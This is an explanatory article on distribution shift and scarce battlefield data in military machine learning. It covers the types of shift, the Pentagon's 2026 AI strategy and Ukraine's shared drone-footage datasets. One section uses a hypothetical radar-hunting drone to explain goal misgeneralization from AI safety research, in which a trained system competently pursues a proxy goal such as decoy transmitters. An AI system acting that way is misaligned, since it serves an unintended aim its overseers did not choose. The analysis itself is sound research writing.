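# Distribution shift and scarce battlefield data in the analysis of military machine learning

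## Distribution shift and the two kinds of failure it can cause

Distribution shift (also called distributional shift) is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. Hospitals, banks and makers of self-driving cars all face it, but armed forces face a severe form because wars supply little training data, conditions change quickly, and the enemy has a strong incentive to alter the system's inputs. A system that did well in testing may then stop working in the field. Researchers in AI safety have also described systems that keep working skilfully, but towards an aim nobody intended. The same change of conditions can cause either failure, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

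### What a measured accuracy means

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. To build a vehicle detector, engineers collect images, and for each image *x* somebody records the correct answer, or label, *y*: "tank", say, or "no tank". The model *f* is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, which turns an image into a guess. A loss function scores how bad each guess is, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers, over and over, to bring down the average loss on the *n* examples:

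average training loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Engineers want to minimize the detector's expected loss on all the images it will ever meet, but nobody can compute that. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the average loss on the training examples is a practical substitute. It is a good substitute if the examples and the later images are random draws from the same source, which statisticians write as one probability distribution P(x, y). Opinion polls rely on the same reasoning, since a random sample of voters represents only the electorate it was drawn from.

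Engineers test a model on examples held back from training. This catches models that have only memorised their training data. It does not catch distribution shift, because the held-back examples almost always come from the same pool as the training examples, as Lohn (2020) pointed out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. If the pool has no examples from winter, the test won't either. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training, testing and use all draw on one distribution. Dietterich (2025) noted in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs from the training distribution, and that error can be arbitrarily large if most inputs in real operations are of kinds that were rare in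 the training data.

An invented example gives a feel for the arithmetic. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in snow. Its test set contains 5% snow, so the test reports

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87, or 87%.

The army then takes the detector into a campaign where 60% of the images show snow:

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.54, or 54%.

The detector is the same in both lines. If *s* is the share of snow, accuracy is 0.90 − 0.60*s*, so the 87% depends on the weather in the test set as well as on the detector.

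An analyst who knew the campaign forecast could have predicted this before deployment by counting each snow image in the old test set 0.60/0.05 = 12 times and each clear image 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42 times, which yields 54%. The textbook's general rule is to weight each example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. The rule fails if the test set has no snow images, because the weight would require dividing by zero. Snow images would then be *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data.

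A system is *brittle* if it works well within some range of conditions and badly, often without warning, outside it. Lohn uses the word in nearly this sense, though he disputes how well it fits neural networks. The armed forces look for such weaknesses through *test and evaluation*, the formal process for checking that a system works before and after it is fielded. The Department of Defense has split its guidance for AI between two documents. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing. Neither kind of testing starts from a guarantee of reliability. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) contrasts machine learning in this respect with control theory, which lets aircraft designers guarantee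 an extremely low chance of failure.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians sort distribution shifts by which part of P(x, y) changes. Hodge and colleagues use the same three categories as the textbook, as does *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large general-purpose models that now underlie much of AI. These models also make unacceptable errors under shift.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label for a given input, P(y|x), does not. For example, snow changes how a tank looks in images, but the correct label is still "tank". Hodge and colleagues list other causes: blurred cameras, more rain or fog than the designers allowed for, a move to a country with different roads and vehicles, and gaps in the training data where collection was too expensive or dangerous.

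In *label shift*, the class frequencies, P(y), change while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. A battlefield with more decoys than vehicles is an example. Russia uses cheap inflatable tanks, launchers and aircraft to draw Ukrainian fire, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), and one Chinese manufacturer advertises models that also imitate heat and radio signatures. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that unarmed decoys made up half of the drone swarms launched at Ukraine. Maurin, who served at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, describes their effect on automated classifiers as his proposal, not something he observed.

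Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of real vehicles and mistakes 20% of decoys for vehicles. If the training data has nine vehicles for every decoy, about 98% of its "vehicle" calls are correct. If it then faces four decoys for every vehicle, only 53% are correct, although both of its error rates are unchanged. A gunner who still trusted the calls would waste nearly half his shells on decoys.

Pure label shift requires that the new decoys resemble the decoys in the training data. A heated inflatable of a type nobody had photographed is a new kind of input and arguably a new class, and authors differ on whether this counts as label shift. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that was previously absent, whereas the textbook's method for correcting label shift assumes that every class appeared in the training data.

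*Concept shift* is a change in the link between input and label, P(y|x), so that the same image now has a different correct label. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a certain commercial truck is civilian, and the enemy then converts that truck into a missile launcher. According to an account from Marine Corps University, Iran has often built launchers on commercial truck chassis and civilian trailers, which made them easier to hide in ordinary traffic. TWZ's *Hellfire Missile Launcher Disguised As Civilian Truck Breaks Cover In Taiwan* describes a launcher that looks like any other truck from the outside.

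This kind of shift is the hardest of the three to repair. The textbook gives the example of all cats becoming "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", with no change in the animals' appearance, so that looking at more animals would not reveal the swap. For a sudden change like this, the textbook offers little remedy except collecting new labels and training again. For a gradual change, engineers can keep updating the existing model. In both cases, the *retraining cycle*, which is the time from noticing that a model is out of date to fielding an updated one, begins to matter.

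Detecting a shift is itself a problem. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, designed to work without labels from the field. Without labels, an alarm cannot detect a change in P(y|x) if P(x) stays the same. The paper counts a batch of data as normal if its inputs come from the same distribution as before, so if only the correct labels have changed, the alarm should sound no more often than it falsely does on ordinary data. For the converted truck, the missing labels would have to come from someone who found out what was inside.

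### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

Complaints that the military "lacks data" can mean that its training data contains too few examples of something, or that the data comes from a setting where that thing never appears. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a civilian example, a car that reads traffic signs. The model may never learn a rare European sign because too few training images show it. Collecting more European photographs would not help a car built for Europe read a Chinese sign, because none of them would contain one.

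*Scarce* data are too few draws from the right source. *Unrepresentative* data are draws from the wrong source, however many there are. The difference shows in the standard breakdown of the error in an estimated average:

expected squared error = variance/n + bias²

More examples shrink the first term but not the second, which does not depend on *n*. In the snow example, a test on 10,000 images drawn in the old proportions would put the detector's accuracy at 87%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. A million images would narrow the margin to less than 0.1 points. The larger test would make the commander more confident in the 87% figure, which would still be 33 points above the detector's 54% accuracy in the campaign.

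Pollsters have had the same problem outside the laboratory. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data" compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with the official count. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37% on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 was off by 14%.

Unbalanced data harms training as well as testing. Training minimises the average error over all images, so if 95% of them show clear weather and 5% show snow, a small improvement in clear weather lowers the average 19 times as much as an equal improvement in snow. Adding another million images in the same proportions does not change that ratio.

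Adding data from a new source is riskier. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this with records from American intensive care units, where a hospital that has used up its own cases can borrow from others. More data from the same source generally helped. Borrowed data sometimes helped and sometimes lowered accuracy, because each addition made the training set larger but could also make it less like the patients the model was for. Their simplest formula treats the mismatch of a combined dataset as a weighted average of the mismatches of its parts. If a programme combines 1,000 images from the front with 9,000 from a training range at home, the range's mismatch therefore gets nine-tenths of the weight. The extra images may still be worth having if vehicles on the range look enough like vehicles at the front, but a larger dataset is not enough reason to add them.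 Shen and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between sources before pooling them.

### The radar-hunting drone

A system that acts can fail in a way that a detector, which only gives answers, cannot. The following hypothetical case defines this failure.

Suppose engineers train a drone to find enemy air-defence radars. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the drone receives a reward only when it reaches a radar. In every training run, the radars are on and are the only transmitters in the area. During the war, the enemy switches the radars off and sets up decoy transmitters a few kilometres away.

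Under distribution shift, one drone might circle and double back until it runs out of fuel. This is a *capability failure*, meaning that the system can no longer do the task competently. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call it capability misgeneralization in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*.

Another drone might fly low along a valley, avoid every obstacle and arrive precisely at a decoy. If it has learned to seek transmitters instead of radars, the failure is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system trained with a correct signal stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Transmission served as a *proxy*, a feature that accompanied the intended aim in training but may not accompany it later. Reaching the radar and reaching the transmitter earned the same reward on every training run, so nothing in the training data favored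 one goal over the other. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the effect in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they expect systems to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective. A strong radio signal is probably easier to learn than the shape of a radar.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as whatever task a system's behavior can be seen as performing well. The system doesn't need an inner representation of that task, so the drone can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything.

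The drone's expert flight to the decoy does not prove goal misgeneralization, however. The drone may seek radars and have mistaken the decoy for one, which would be an error of recognition. Or it may carry only a radio receiver, in which case it could not find a silent radar whatever its goal. Whether this second case counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues use the term only if the system can achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, and they test for this by asking whether a little further tuning would get it to do so. A drone with only a receiver fails that test, so they would call its failure one of capability. Langosco and colleagues require only that the system act in a goal-directed way and earn little of the intended reward, so the same drone could qualify. The clearest evidence would come from a drone with a good camera that can recognise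 a silent radar but flies past one on its way to the decoy.

*Misspecification* is a fault in the training objective itself, which fails to capture what the designers wanted. Suppose the engineers had written the reward as "reach the strongest transmitter", thinking this was equivalent to what they wanted. By going to the decoy, the drone would then be doing what it was rewarded for. To distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, one can check whether the original reward function would give a reward for reaching a decoy. The objective was wrong if it would give the full reward, but if it would give none, the objective was right and the fault lies in what the drone learned from it.

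The kind of failure affects what needs fixing. Better navigation might help the drone that wanders, but it would bring the drone that chases transmitters to the decoy sooner. Ngo and colleagues make the general point that a system that predicts the world more accurately can plan more competently towards the wrong goal. An enemy who discovers that a drone chases transmitters can also choose where it goes, which he can't do with a drone that flies at random.

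Lost skill and wrong goals are harder to tell apart in systems that only classify. Langosco and colleagues concede this difficulty for supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples and was used to produce the vehicle detector. If that detector had learned to look for dark shapes on pale ground and failed in snow for that reason, one could say either that it had lost its skill at finding tanks or that it was still skilled at finding something other than tanks.

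## The view that war itself withholds the data

Many defence analysts think that developers can seldom get missing battlefield data as easily as they could photograph snow for a vehicle detector that fails in it. There is no combat to record in peacetime, wartime records are hard to gather and harder to label, and the enemy hides or falsifies what he can. On this view, the shortage will outlast any particular effort to collect more data, and armed forces should use machine learning only for tasks that have good data.

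### Failures that are certain to come but hard to name

Holland Michel (2021) made this argument about autonomous military systems in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). These systems have to collect data about their surroundings while they operate, and Holland Michel wrote that those data must be complete, relevant, accurate, and aligned with the data engineers used to develop and test the system. Of these requirements, only alignment concerns distribution shift. A weapon can also fail in familiar conditions because its sensors missed something or the enemy fed them false data.

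Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, written when the report came out, gives examples. A camera trained in the desert glare of the White Sands missile range might misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning, which is a failure of alignment. A robot scout that gets its location from a nearby phone mast might receive false data from the enemy and mark the wrong street as safe, which is a failure of accuracy. Holland Michel told the magazine that even a weapon meant to attack only other machines could end up targeting people if it collected incomplete data about a building.

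In his account, good data is hard to collect in conflict because conflict is harsh, dynamic, complex and adversarial. The battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample engineers use to build and test a system, so the system will eventually fail on an input it cannot handle. Testers cannot anticipate that failure because the sample did not include the input. Popular Science gives the example of a camera that mistakes trees for civilians, an error soldiers can watch for if tests have revealed it. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting. The title refers to failures of this kind, which an army knows will happen but cannot identify in advance.

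Testing can easily miss a failure that is almost certain to occur in war. Suppose one engagement in a thousand contains some mix of heat, dust and clutter that makes a weapon pick the wrong target. A programme of 100 trials has a 90% chance of never encountering that mix (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A war with 5,000 engagements has a 99% chance of encountering it at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). These figures assume that the trials sample the same conditions as the war. In that case more trials would help, but *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with defence systems, warns that testers can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

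Holland Michel went further in the announcement by UNIDIR (2021), saying that all complex weapons fail but that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for whole classes of failure. Problems caused by fog, false signals and odd heat sources are foreseeable, and an army can forbid a weapon's use in fog without knowing which foggy scene would fool it. The fact that failure is inevitable also doesn't determine how often it happens. Over a long war, a weapon that errs once in a thousand engagements and one that errs once in three are both certain to fail, but a commander would treat them differently.

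Even rare failures matter under the law of war, because soldiers who trust a machine still have a duty to avoid unintended harm. Holland Michel imagined a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as almost empty of civilians. Soldiers acting on that rating might not know it was wrong or have time to check it. He asked how states could hold anyone accountable for a failure point that existing tests could not have revealed. UNIDIR put the same problem of individual responsibility on the agenda of an event held alongside the August 2021 UN talks on autonomous weapons.

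### Too few wars, and an enemy who hides

Armies also buy *decision-support systems*, software that maps forces, proposes courses of action or forecasts what an enemy will do. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner, is a guide for commanders considering using one.

The guide calls distribution shift *context shift*. It illustrates this mainly with overhead images of Houston in the United States, Orenburg in Russia and Liers in Germany, which look so different that a model trained to pick out flooded buildings in Houston might do badly in the other two places. The guide gives no accuracy figures for this example, so it only illustrates the risk. The guide also cites a real case, in which models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020 as the pandemic changed people's habits.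 Operators can't always see that performance has dropped.

*Skewed data* are a second worry. A commander's information about his own army is uneven, because units with poor communications may send inaccurate reports while a single sensor floods the system with readings from one area. His information about the enemy is worse, because some adversaries are better than others at avoiding surveillance and some practise deception. A model trained on such records learns most about the forces that were easiest to observe.

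Data is also scarce because some events are rare. An analyst who wants to predict uprisings can collect vast numbers of social media posts but has at most a few hundred uprisings to match them with, which limits what a model can learn about uprisings, however many posts there are. CSET adds that adversaries try to conceal their most valuable capabilities, which are often rare to begin with.

The Dupuy Institute, which studies past battles, describes a combat model that analysts validated on only 149 historical engagements. Most of the validation concerned fights of one to three days, so the institute advises less confidence in results for shorter or longer ones. An estimate of how often attackers win, based on 149 battles, would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the battles were sorted into eight equal groups by terrain and season, the margin within each group would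 exceed 20 points. In *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017), the institute acknowledges that history cannot predict future combat, if only because the weapons will be different, but argues that it provides more, and more accurate, information about real combat than any other source.

Engineers who lack real data can make artificial data with a simulator. CSET thinks this works well for missiles, tanks, planes and ships, because engineers understand the mechanics and can check the simulator against physical tests. They can do neither for almost any social or political question. A model trained on simulated enemy commanders would learn the simulator builders' beliefs about the enemy. Accurate simulation is difficult even in weather forecasting, where meteorologists have long records, good instruments and well-understood physics but can forecast reliably only about a week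 ahead.

Some questions would stay uncertain even with unlimited data. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, an observer knows the chance of heads to within about one percentage point, but can still only guess the next flip. The CSET paper puts "What will the enemy do?" in this class and compares it to rock, paper, scissors. Unlike a coin, a player who learns that his opponent can predict him will play differently.

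### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach a similar conclusion through economics. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. *Prediction* means filling in missing information from available information. *Judgment* means deciding what is worth pursuing and what is off limits, which in war includes the mission's aims and the rules of engagement. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment, much as a fall in the price of bread raises demand for butter. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that good data and clear judgment may be harder to come by in war than in commerce. They therefore expect armies that rely more on AI to depend more on people. When he spoke to Georgia Tech, Lindsay left open whether machines could one day take over judgment too.

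An earlier paper by Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorts military tasks by these two ingredients.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

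For the top right-hand cell, Goldfarb and Lindsay fear that a weapon with a clearly defined goal but poor data will fire on civilians or on its own side. This would be a capability failure, because the weapon would have the right goal but make a wrong prediction.

The top left-hand cell looks safest, which can be checked against a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024) examined the packages of spare parts that US Air Force units take to last them 30 days. A unit with too few parts may be unable to carry out its mission, but surplus parts waste money. Using historical records for the A-10C attack aircraft, the study compared several machine-learning models with the Air Force's existing software, which assumes a probability distribution for failures. Machine learning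 predicted better and was much more cost-effective. However, the existing method came close to the same performance when the researchers updated it with data, so much of the gain seems to have come simply from using the records.

Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a package planned from peacetime data would be adequate in wartime. Their models could not estimate truly rare failures, which may become more common in war. A task with plentiful data in peacetime can therefore have sparse data once fighting starts. Zhang and colleagues expect regular retraining to help the models adapt, however.

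They advise using AI only to predict failures, not to solve the larger problem of which depot should send which part to which base. They describe current methods as "data hungry", and dividing the failures among many depots and bases would leave too few in each place to learn from. If the records hold 100 failures of a pump, chance alone makes the estimated failure rate uncertain by about 10% (1/√100). If 25 bases share those failures equally, each has four, and the uncertainty at each base is 50% (1/√4).

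For rare failures, the RAND researchers suggest adjusting the model to err towards predicting too many. A unit can usually tolerate an extra pump. A weapon that erred towards identifying too many targets would kill people, so this remedy for scarce data doesn't carry over from logistics to targeting.

### The same complaint in China

Chinese military authors report a similar shortage. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles published from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Some of their authors worry that China, which has not fought a war in more than four decades, lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons. Exercises produce data but lack the scale and intensity of real combat, and simulations take time and money.

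Some of these authors doubt that a war would supply the missing data. They argue that nobody can credibly label what sensors record amid confusion and enemy deception. A drone may film a burning vehicle, but if no one can reach the wreck, the label may be a guess. An army could end a campaign with enormous archives but few examples fit for training.

Other complaints in the same articles have little to do with war. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exist only on paper. Zhang and colleagues found that extracting Air Force maintenance records meant working by hand through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then cleaning the results. Money and better databases can fix these problems, so the case for a permanent shortage has to rest on the enemy's secrecy, the rarity of wars and how quickly they change.

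The Chinese authors proposed working around the shortage with simulated data, methods that learn from small samples, and *transfer learning*, which reuses what a model has learned on a related problem. They also wanted help from commercial firms that process data.

Writers in rival countries describe the same problem, which suggests it may be real, but Bresnick's evidence is about perceptions. Only 20 of the 59 papers came from people affiliated with the Chinese military or its academies, and even they may not know about its latest systems. Because open criticism can damage a career in China, Bresnick also counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. That is a reasonable way to read censored writing, though it could treat an ordinary wish for better technology as an admission of failure.

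### Which tasks the argument covers

The argument is strongest for predictions of an enemy's choices. Past cases are few, the enemy conceals his plans, no physical law connects his situation to his decision, and he can change his mind. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected in 2020 that if AI became good at predicting the solution to some problem, a savvy adversary would try to change the problem. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, adds corrupted data, legal limits on collection and barriers created by secrecy rules, and concludes that AI will not eliminate strategic surprise. Yet Brenner also expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to distrust forecasts of a particular enemy decision than to distrust every forecast about politics or war.

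The view that war itself withholds the data applies much less well to recognizing vehicle types. A crew can hide a tank's shape but cannot change it from day to day, and engineers can photograph tanks in peacetime. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes one image collection from public sources, with 18 classes of military vehicle, and another from videos that a European defence project recorded at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. Both collections could be made without waiting for a war. Data gathered outside battle has long helped gunners too. In the American Civil War, according to NDU Press (2026), they aimed more accurately with the help of tables calculated from experimental firings. A war in progress can also provide images, as the war in Ukraine has.

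Vehicle data are still hard to get. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) reports that military datasets are often small and sensitive and that public sources offer little variety, although synthetic images have brought clear gains. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) finds that radar datasets have too few labelled examples, too few types of target, and far more images of common targets than of rare ones, partly because labelling radar images is expensive and takes expertise. More money would ease that kind of scarcity, but it could not ease a shortage of past wars.

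Even a large collection from a test range may be unrepresentative. Cameras in Norway can record a tank from every side without recording how a frightened crew would cover it with branches and netting at the front. CSET's example of flooded buildings raises the same problem, and war does not prevent an analyst from obtaining and labelling images of Orenburg. Both examples are better evidence for the need to test carefully in new places than for the claim that war withholds data.

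The scope of each source affects how far its claims about scarce data apply. The CSET guide excludes tools that select tactical targets, so its warnings about scarce data do not settle how well a vehicle recogniser can work. Goldfarb and Lindsay classed targeting as a task with sparse data. That seems right for a launcher that the enemy has never shown in public, but doubtful for a tank that has been in service around the world for 50 years. Telling a fighter from a civilian is harder than recognising either vehicle, because the difference may lie in what a person is doing or intends to do, which a larger collection of photographs may not show.

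### Limits on use

If scarcity varies this much from task to task, a general ban on machine learning would be a poor response, and these analysts do not propose one. CSET advises commanders to authorise a decision-support system for a particular time, place and context, and to remain able to adjust or end its use as conditions change. It also recommends that operators train on the system and, if it supports lethal decisions, pass an examination. Units should renew their certification often, appoint an officer for responsible AI, and record failures. CSET's model is the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, an automatic gun that defends ships. It can fire by itself, but crews enable that mode only under strict conditions.

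These rules depend on somebody noticing that conditions have changed. Crews can check a gun's surroundings against a list, but a commander may have no such list for software that no longer suits current conditions, and the guide acknowledges that operators cannot always see performance fall. Continuous certification is supposed to detect such declines, but it needs fresh cases with known answers, which are scarce.

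For tasks with too few observations, CSET prefers traditional intelligence analysis, arguing that it draws on a richer understanding of each case. This is plausible, but human analysts have the same few wars to learn from and face the same deception. Scarce data can justify distrust of a model without showing that human analysts or another method would do better. The RAND researchers compared a model with the method already in use for aircraft parts, and the existing method did worse. That result may not hold for forecasts of an enemy's plans, where a fair comparison would need many past forecasts with known outcomes.

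Armed forces have meanwhile pursued military AI. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that the US military has adopted decision-support systems, such as the Maven Smart System, at its combatant command headquarters around the globe. With Maven, 20 people in one army corps did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, just after the period when the journal articles expressing concern appeared. The military was seeking AI for every domain of war, including software to support commanders' decisions.

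## The view that more data and faster updating will close the gap

Many officials and engineers regard brittleness as a problem of supply and upkeep. On their view, a detector fails in snow because its makers gave it too few snowy images, and they can put that right. Soldiers record the images it gets wrong, specialists label them, and engineers train the model again. In the invented example of the vehicle detector, accuracy fell to 54% in a snowy campaign. If new images raised its accuracy in snow from 30% to 80%, its accuracy over the campaign would become

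0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.84, or 84%.

Fast updating can work even if nobody foresees every failure. An army may not know before a war that its infrared sensors mistake hot radiators for people, but after the first such error engineers can add radiators to the training data for every sensor it owns. Where soldiers cannot record something, engineers can simulate it or start from a general model that needs only a few examples. The argument that war makes data permanently scarce would then matter less, because an army could manage with little data if it kept that data current. However, somebody still has to notice the first error, and if the sensor was aiming a weapon, people may already have been killed by the time engineers retrain the model.

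### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, to treat speed as decisive in military AI. In his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he told readers to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI safety usually means that a system pursues what its designers intend.

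Much of the memorandum concerns access to data. Hegseth wrote that two decades of operations had given the United States combat data that no other military could replicate, but that this advantage was meaningless if developers could not use the data. He gave the department's components 30 days to send their data catalogues to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which may order the release of any data to users with clearance and a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses that office's request has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official.

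These rules may free much useful data, but the duty to keep data catalogues dates from May 2021. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the new strategy was the Pentagon's third of its kind in four years, so earlier orders had evidently not been enough. Much of the data also comes from campaigns against insurgents who had no air force and little means of jamming, so even a large amount of it could be unrepresentative of a war against a major power.

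Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Programme managers must require modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. A project called Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation. For systems in the field, he wanted feedback within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

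The 30-day deadline applies to new releases from AI companies. A model released last month may be more robust in general, but it will contain no information about a decoy that appeared at the front last week unless someone supplies pictures of it. The memorandum requires officials to measure cycle times for updates that add such data, but sets no deadline for them.

Lauri Vasankari, a former Finnish naval officer, argues in *War Machine Learning* (2026), his doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, that new data and new versions invalidate earlier assurance that a system works, or at least call for fresh tests. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. If the board waived repeat tests, a unit could receive a new model every month with no current evidence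 that it works.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology and leaving out reliability. The criticism is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", on which an unreliable system should score badly. But he did not ask for measures of accuracy in unfamiliar conditions.

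His judgment about risk is easiest to defend where users can catch and undo an error. Office workers can correct a bad summary, and the department's GenAI.mil platform, which had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, is used for plenty of routine office work. *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, from The Decoder, reports that the platform is also used for military planning and combat operations, and that the Navy has adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy. A single rule for all of these tasks is hard to justify. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees more caution in two presidential directives of June 2026, although faster adoption is also a stated aim of both.

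### Five million frames from Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence that a country at war can collect labelled data on a large scale. *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* (Hunder, January 2026) reported that the country had gathered millions of hours of drone footage since the Russian invasion of February 2022. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defence minister, had called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries. *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (The Star, 2026) reported that allies and companies wanted the data to train models that recognise how people and machines look and behave on a battlefield.

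Footage is of limited use for training a detector until someone labels what it shows. In March, when the cabinet opened the data to companies and partner countries, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* that it had millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. By August the total was 5 million, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames are on a training platform called Avengers Labs, and the ministry keeps adding more. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, and aircraft such as the Shahed attack drone.

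Five million frames contain less information than five million separate photographs, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of frames, *m* is the number from each flight, and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same flight, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose 50,000 flights supplied 100 frames each and ρ is 0.5. The effective number is then 5,000,000/50.5, or about 99,000. That would still be a very large collection by military standards.

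The ministry used the frames to train a detection system that now processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, by day and night. This is a useful result from a real war, but the ministry's announcement doesn't state how often the system reports a target that isn't there. Calculating a detection rate also requires a count of all the targets in the video, and if people made that count, they would have missed any tank hidden too well for them to see. The 70% comes from the war that supplied the training data, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would work in another war.

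Ukrainian companies can apply to train their own models on the platform if they have no Russian owners, managers or businesses, are under no sanctions, and do not operate in occupied territory. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use a separate service, the Brave1 Dataroom, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom With Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies*. The Dataroom supplies ordinary and thermal images of aircraft in different weather and at different times of day, mainly to help companies build drones that intercept other drones.

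Britain became the first foreign partner in August 2026, as the UK government announced in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A month later it invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Denmark followed in November. Its armed forces' new AI Centre will carry out the agreement and invite Danish companies and research institutions to take part, according to *Denmark gains access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs AI platform* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026).

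Partners train their models on the platform without direct access to the dataset, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine explained in *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Livingstone reports that Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the case for fast updating abroad. A partner's model will lag behind conditions at the front by at least the length of the delay. Developers who cannot inspect the images will also find it harder to judge how far they differ from conditions at home, a comparison Shen and colleagues recommended making before pooling data from two sources.

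Partners have only begun to decide how to use the data. A defence source told Janes, a defence-intelligence publisher, that Britain was considering it for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). One of the first British trials uses buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at a military site. It combines Ukrainian data with British technology, so its engineers will have to find out whether patterns learned in a war zone hold at a British base, where the intruders may be protesters. B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) pointed out that the Danish announcement did not specify which military tasks the models would serve or when they would be ready.

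### The Finnish Navy's sonar images

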